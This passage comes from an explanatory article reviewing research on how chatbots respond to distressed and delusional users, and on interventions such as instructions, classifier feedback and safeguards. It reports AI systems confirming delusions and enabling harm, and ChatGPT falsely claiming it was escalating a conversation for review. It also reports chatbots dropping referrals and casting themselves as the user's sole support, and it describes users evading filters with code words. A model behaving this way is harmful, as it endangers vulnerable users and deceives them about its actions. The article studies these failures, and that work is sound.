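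The worst result came from OLMo-3-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In those last four turns, it directed users to outside help in 37.2% of its replies when they were only distressed, but in 8.3% when they also had a delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B did much better, recommending help more often when a delusion was present.

The models that failed had recognised the user's distress, but they failed because they accepted the user's premises. When the researchers asked them to rate the distress, the chatbots recognised it as at least moderate in 88% or more of the final turns, with or without a delusion. Among the downloadable models, 73% to 81% of replies that validated a deluded user's emotions also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% when there was no delusion.

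Each false premise a chatbot accepts seems to make later objections harder, an effect Aquilina and colleagues call "narrative debt". In conversations involving delusions, longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer recommendations to seek help (a correlation of −0.44). This doesn't prove that accepting premises makes a chatbot less likely to recommend help, since a model prone to accepting false premises may be poor at recommending help for other reasons.

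A chatbot can argue for a safe action and strengthen the delusion at the same time. In Nicholls and colleagues' test, the fictional user believed that he lived in a computer simulation and wanted to stop taking mood stabilisers. Gemini 3 Pro urged him to keep taking them, arguing that they protected his ability to record the simulation's glitches. That might keep him on his medication for a week, but he would lose that reason to take it if he later decided that Gemini was wrong about the simulation.

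### Instructions that helped

Aquilina and colleagues tried different instructions on the four downloadable models. The most obvious instruction was to assess the user's distress before replying. When there was no delusion, this cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times their usual level. When there was a delusion, that ratio was 2.69 times higher, or about 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69), so the instruction barely reduced the odds. These figures show that the benefit disappeared, although the abstract describes the instruction as backfiring. The instruction also made the models more likely to recommend help, but no less likely to confirm the delusion.

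A two-step instruction did reduce confirmation of delusions. The model first judged whether the user held a delusional belief, then wrote itself advice on how to respond before replying. Judging alone had no statistically significant effect on confirmation, and writing advice alone did not increase recommendations to seek help. Even with both steps, the models' odds of recommending help were about 30% lower when the user had a delusion than when the user did not. Because the simulated users reacted to each reply, the conversations diverged, so the comparison measures whole conversations more than individual replies.

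Shimgekar and colleagues gave chatbots more specific information by showing them, at every turn, the classifier's score for delusion-related language in the simulated user's latest message. With GPT-5, the score rose by about 0.02 a turn when the chatbot didn't see it and fell by 0.019 a turn when it did. The two other models tested showed similar reversals. The method needs no retraining, so a company could add it to an existing product.

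As a check, two people read 100 of the conversations and judged whether the delusional language had decreased. Their judgements matched the condition, with or without the score, 88% of the time. However, the same classifier supplied the score and measured the result. A chatbot could also lower the score by changing the subject while the user's belief stayed unchanged.

The simulated users in these experiments could not switch to a rival chatbot, so the experiments provide some evidence about q, the harm that remains in the conversation, but none about s.

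### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Moore and colleagues note that both companies have added restrictions to their chatbots to address mental health problems. In August 2025 OpenAI announced plans to make ChatGPT better at detecting distress and pointing users to evidence-based resources, according to Scientific American. GPT-5 came out a few days later, and users complained that it was cold and rigid.

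GPT-5's coldness did not stop it from validating delusions. In September 2025, a researcher on Nicholls and colleagues' study played a depressed, withdrawn man called Lee in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5. Over 116 turns, the chatbot took the name "Anima", claimed to be becoming conscious, and helped him log evidence that reality was a simulation.

OpenAI meant its next versions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, to be warmer and have stronger safeguards. The company reported that they handled mental health and emotional reliance better. It also trains its models on "safe completions", which favour redirecting a request over refusing it outright.

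Nicholls and colleagues tested the result by giving five models the conversation with Lee as if it were their own, then sending further messages from him. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o averaged 1.51 for risky behaviour and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.12. GPT-4o became riskier as the researchers included more of the conversation, while GPT-5.2 became safer, apparently because the earlier messages made it clearer that Lee was unwell.

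GPT-5.2 also showed how a chatbot might change course without seeming to abandon someone. It apologised for having gone along with Lee's metaphors earlier. When he asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, it refused to present the simulation as fact but offered a different letter, in which he would tell them that he was frightened and not coping alone. Nobody knows whether a real person in his position would send that letter.

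Anthropic began to measure how often its models encouraged delusions, and reported marked improvements in Claude Opus 4.5 over the previous generation. In Nicholls and colleagues' test, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26 for risky behaviour. It was weakest on philosophical questions with no earlier conversation. Anthropic's written principles allow Claude to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious, and it did so when Lee suggested that the two of them were the only conscious minds. When 50 turns of earlier conversation were included, it told him he was looking at "a mirror".

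The warmth ratings show that a model can be warm without agreeing, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep users without validating their delusions. GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 received the highest warmth score in the study when it had the whole conversation. Developers probably have to train for this combination deliberately, because research cited by Aquilina and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them more likely to validate false beliefs.

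These results come from one invented user and, in nearly all cases, a single reply to each message. The researchers tested the models through an API, so the apps people use may behave differently.

Detecting a problem achieves little unless it leads to action. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts. After Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review.

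### Becoming the user's only support

A chatbot that stays in the conversation may replace people who could help more. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested this in conversations about suicidal thoughts rather than delusions. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, and the scripted user then declined it up to ten times.

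One chatbot nearly always stopped recommending help after the user's first refusal, while another almost always continued through all ten refusals. Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped sooner.

Repeating a helpline number ten times isn't obviously better, and could drive people away. Gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to help someone in a suicidal crisis, recommends finding out what is keeping the person from getting help. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about this. A chatbot could stay in the conversation and ask the man with the porch light what worries him about seeing a doctor, without taking the doctor's place.

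Warmth may also increase the danger if the safeguards fail. Nicholls told 404 Media that the more people like a model and think of it as an entity, the more weight they may give to false ideas it reinforces (*Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*).

### False alarms and lost support

Any response aimed only at people with delusions will sometimes reach people who have none. When Aquilina and colleagues asked models to judge whether a user was deluded, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that contained a delusion.

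Even a far better detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because delusions are rare among chatbot users. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so 94% of its flags would be wrong.

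How much those errors matter depends on what the chatbot does next. A novelist banned for writing a deluded character loses a tool they use for work, whereas answering a question about whether the scene is fiction takes only a few seconds. Gentler responses can therefore rely on weaker evidence, which is another reason to prefer them.

Bans are hardest on people with nobody else to talk to. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, argue that cutting off a conversation during a crisis may cause harm because it effectively abandons the person. *Delusions by design* raises the possibility that a predictable chatbot could serve some people with psychosis as a harmless "conversational anchor". If so, a ban would also take away some benefit to them, and 1 − s × r doesn't include that loss.

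Training chatbots to respond like therapists could also make them worse at ordinary criticism. An example in the comments on the LessWrong post *AI induced psychosis a shallow investigation* is a researcher with a bad plan, who needs to hear what is wrong with it but might get gentle questions instead. The commenters did not measure this effect, but most people who bring a chatbot a mistaken idea are not deluded and would be better off with a plain correction.

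### Users who learn to hide their beliefs

If the man with the porch light learns that the word "signals" triggers a warning, he can ask for help with a spreadsheet of flash times for an electronics project. The chatbot then assists with the delusion without any sign that it is one. People with AI companions already avoid certain words to get around safeguards, like the user who wrote "glow" for "love". Nobody seems to have measured how often people with delusions do the same, and in studies that count delusional messages, this concealment would look like an improvement.

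People have a stronger reason to hide how they feel when they fear what will happen if they disclose it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people in crisis avoid helplines because a call might get them held in hospital against their will. A chatbot that scores its users' mental state could have the same effect if they suspect that anyone else will see the score. Shimgekar and colleagues say that such scores may count as health data, and that companies should get consent and explain what they infer and how they use it.

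*Delusions by design* proposes one way to obtain that consent, a "digital advance statement". A person could record, while well, how they want a chatbot to respond if they start to become ill, much as some psychiatric patients do for their treatment. People have less reason to evade a rule they wrote themselves. But only people who already know they are at risk can write such a statement, and most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had been worsened by chatbots were in their first episode.
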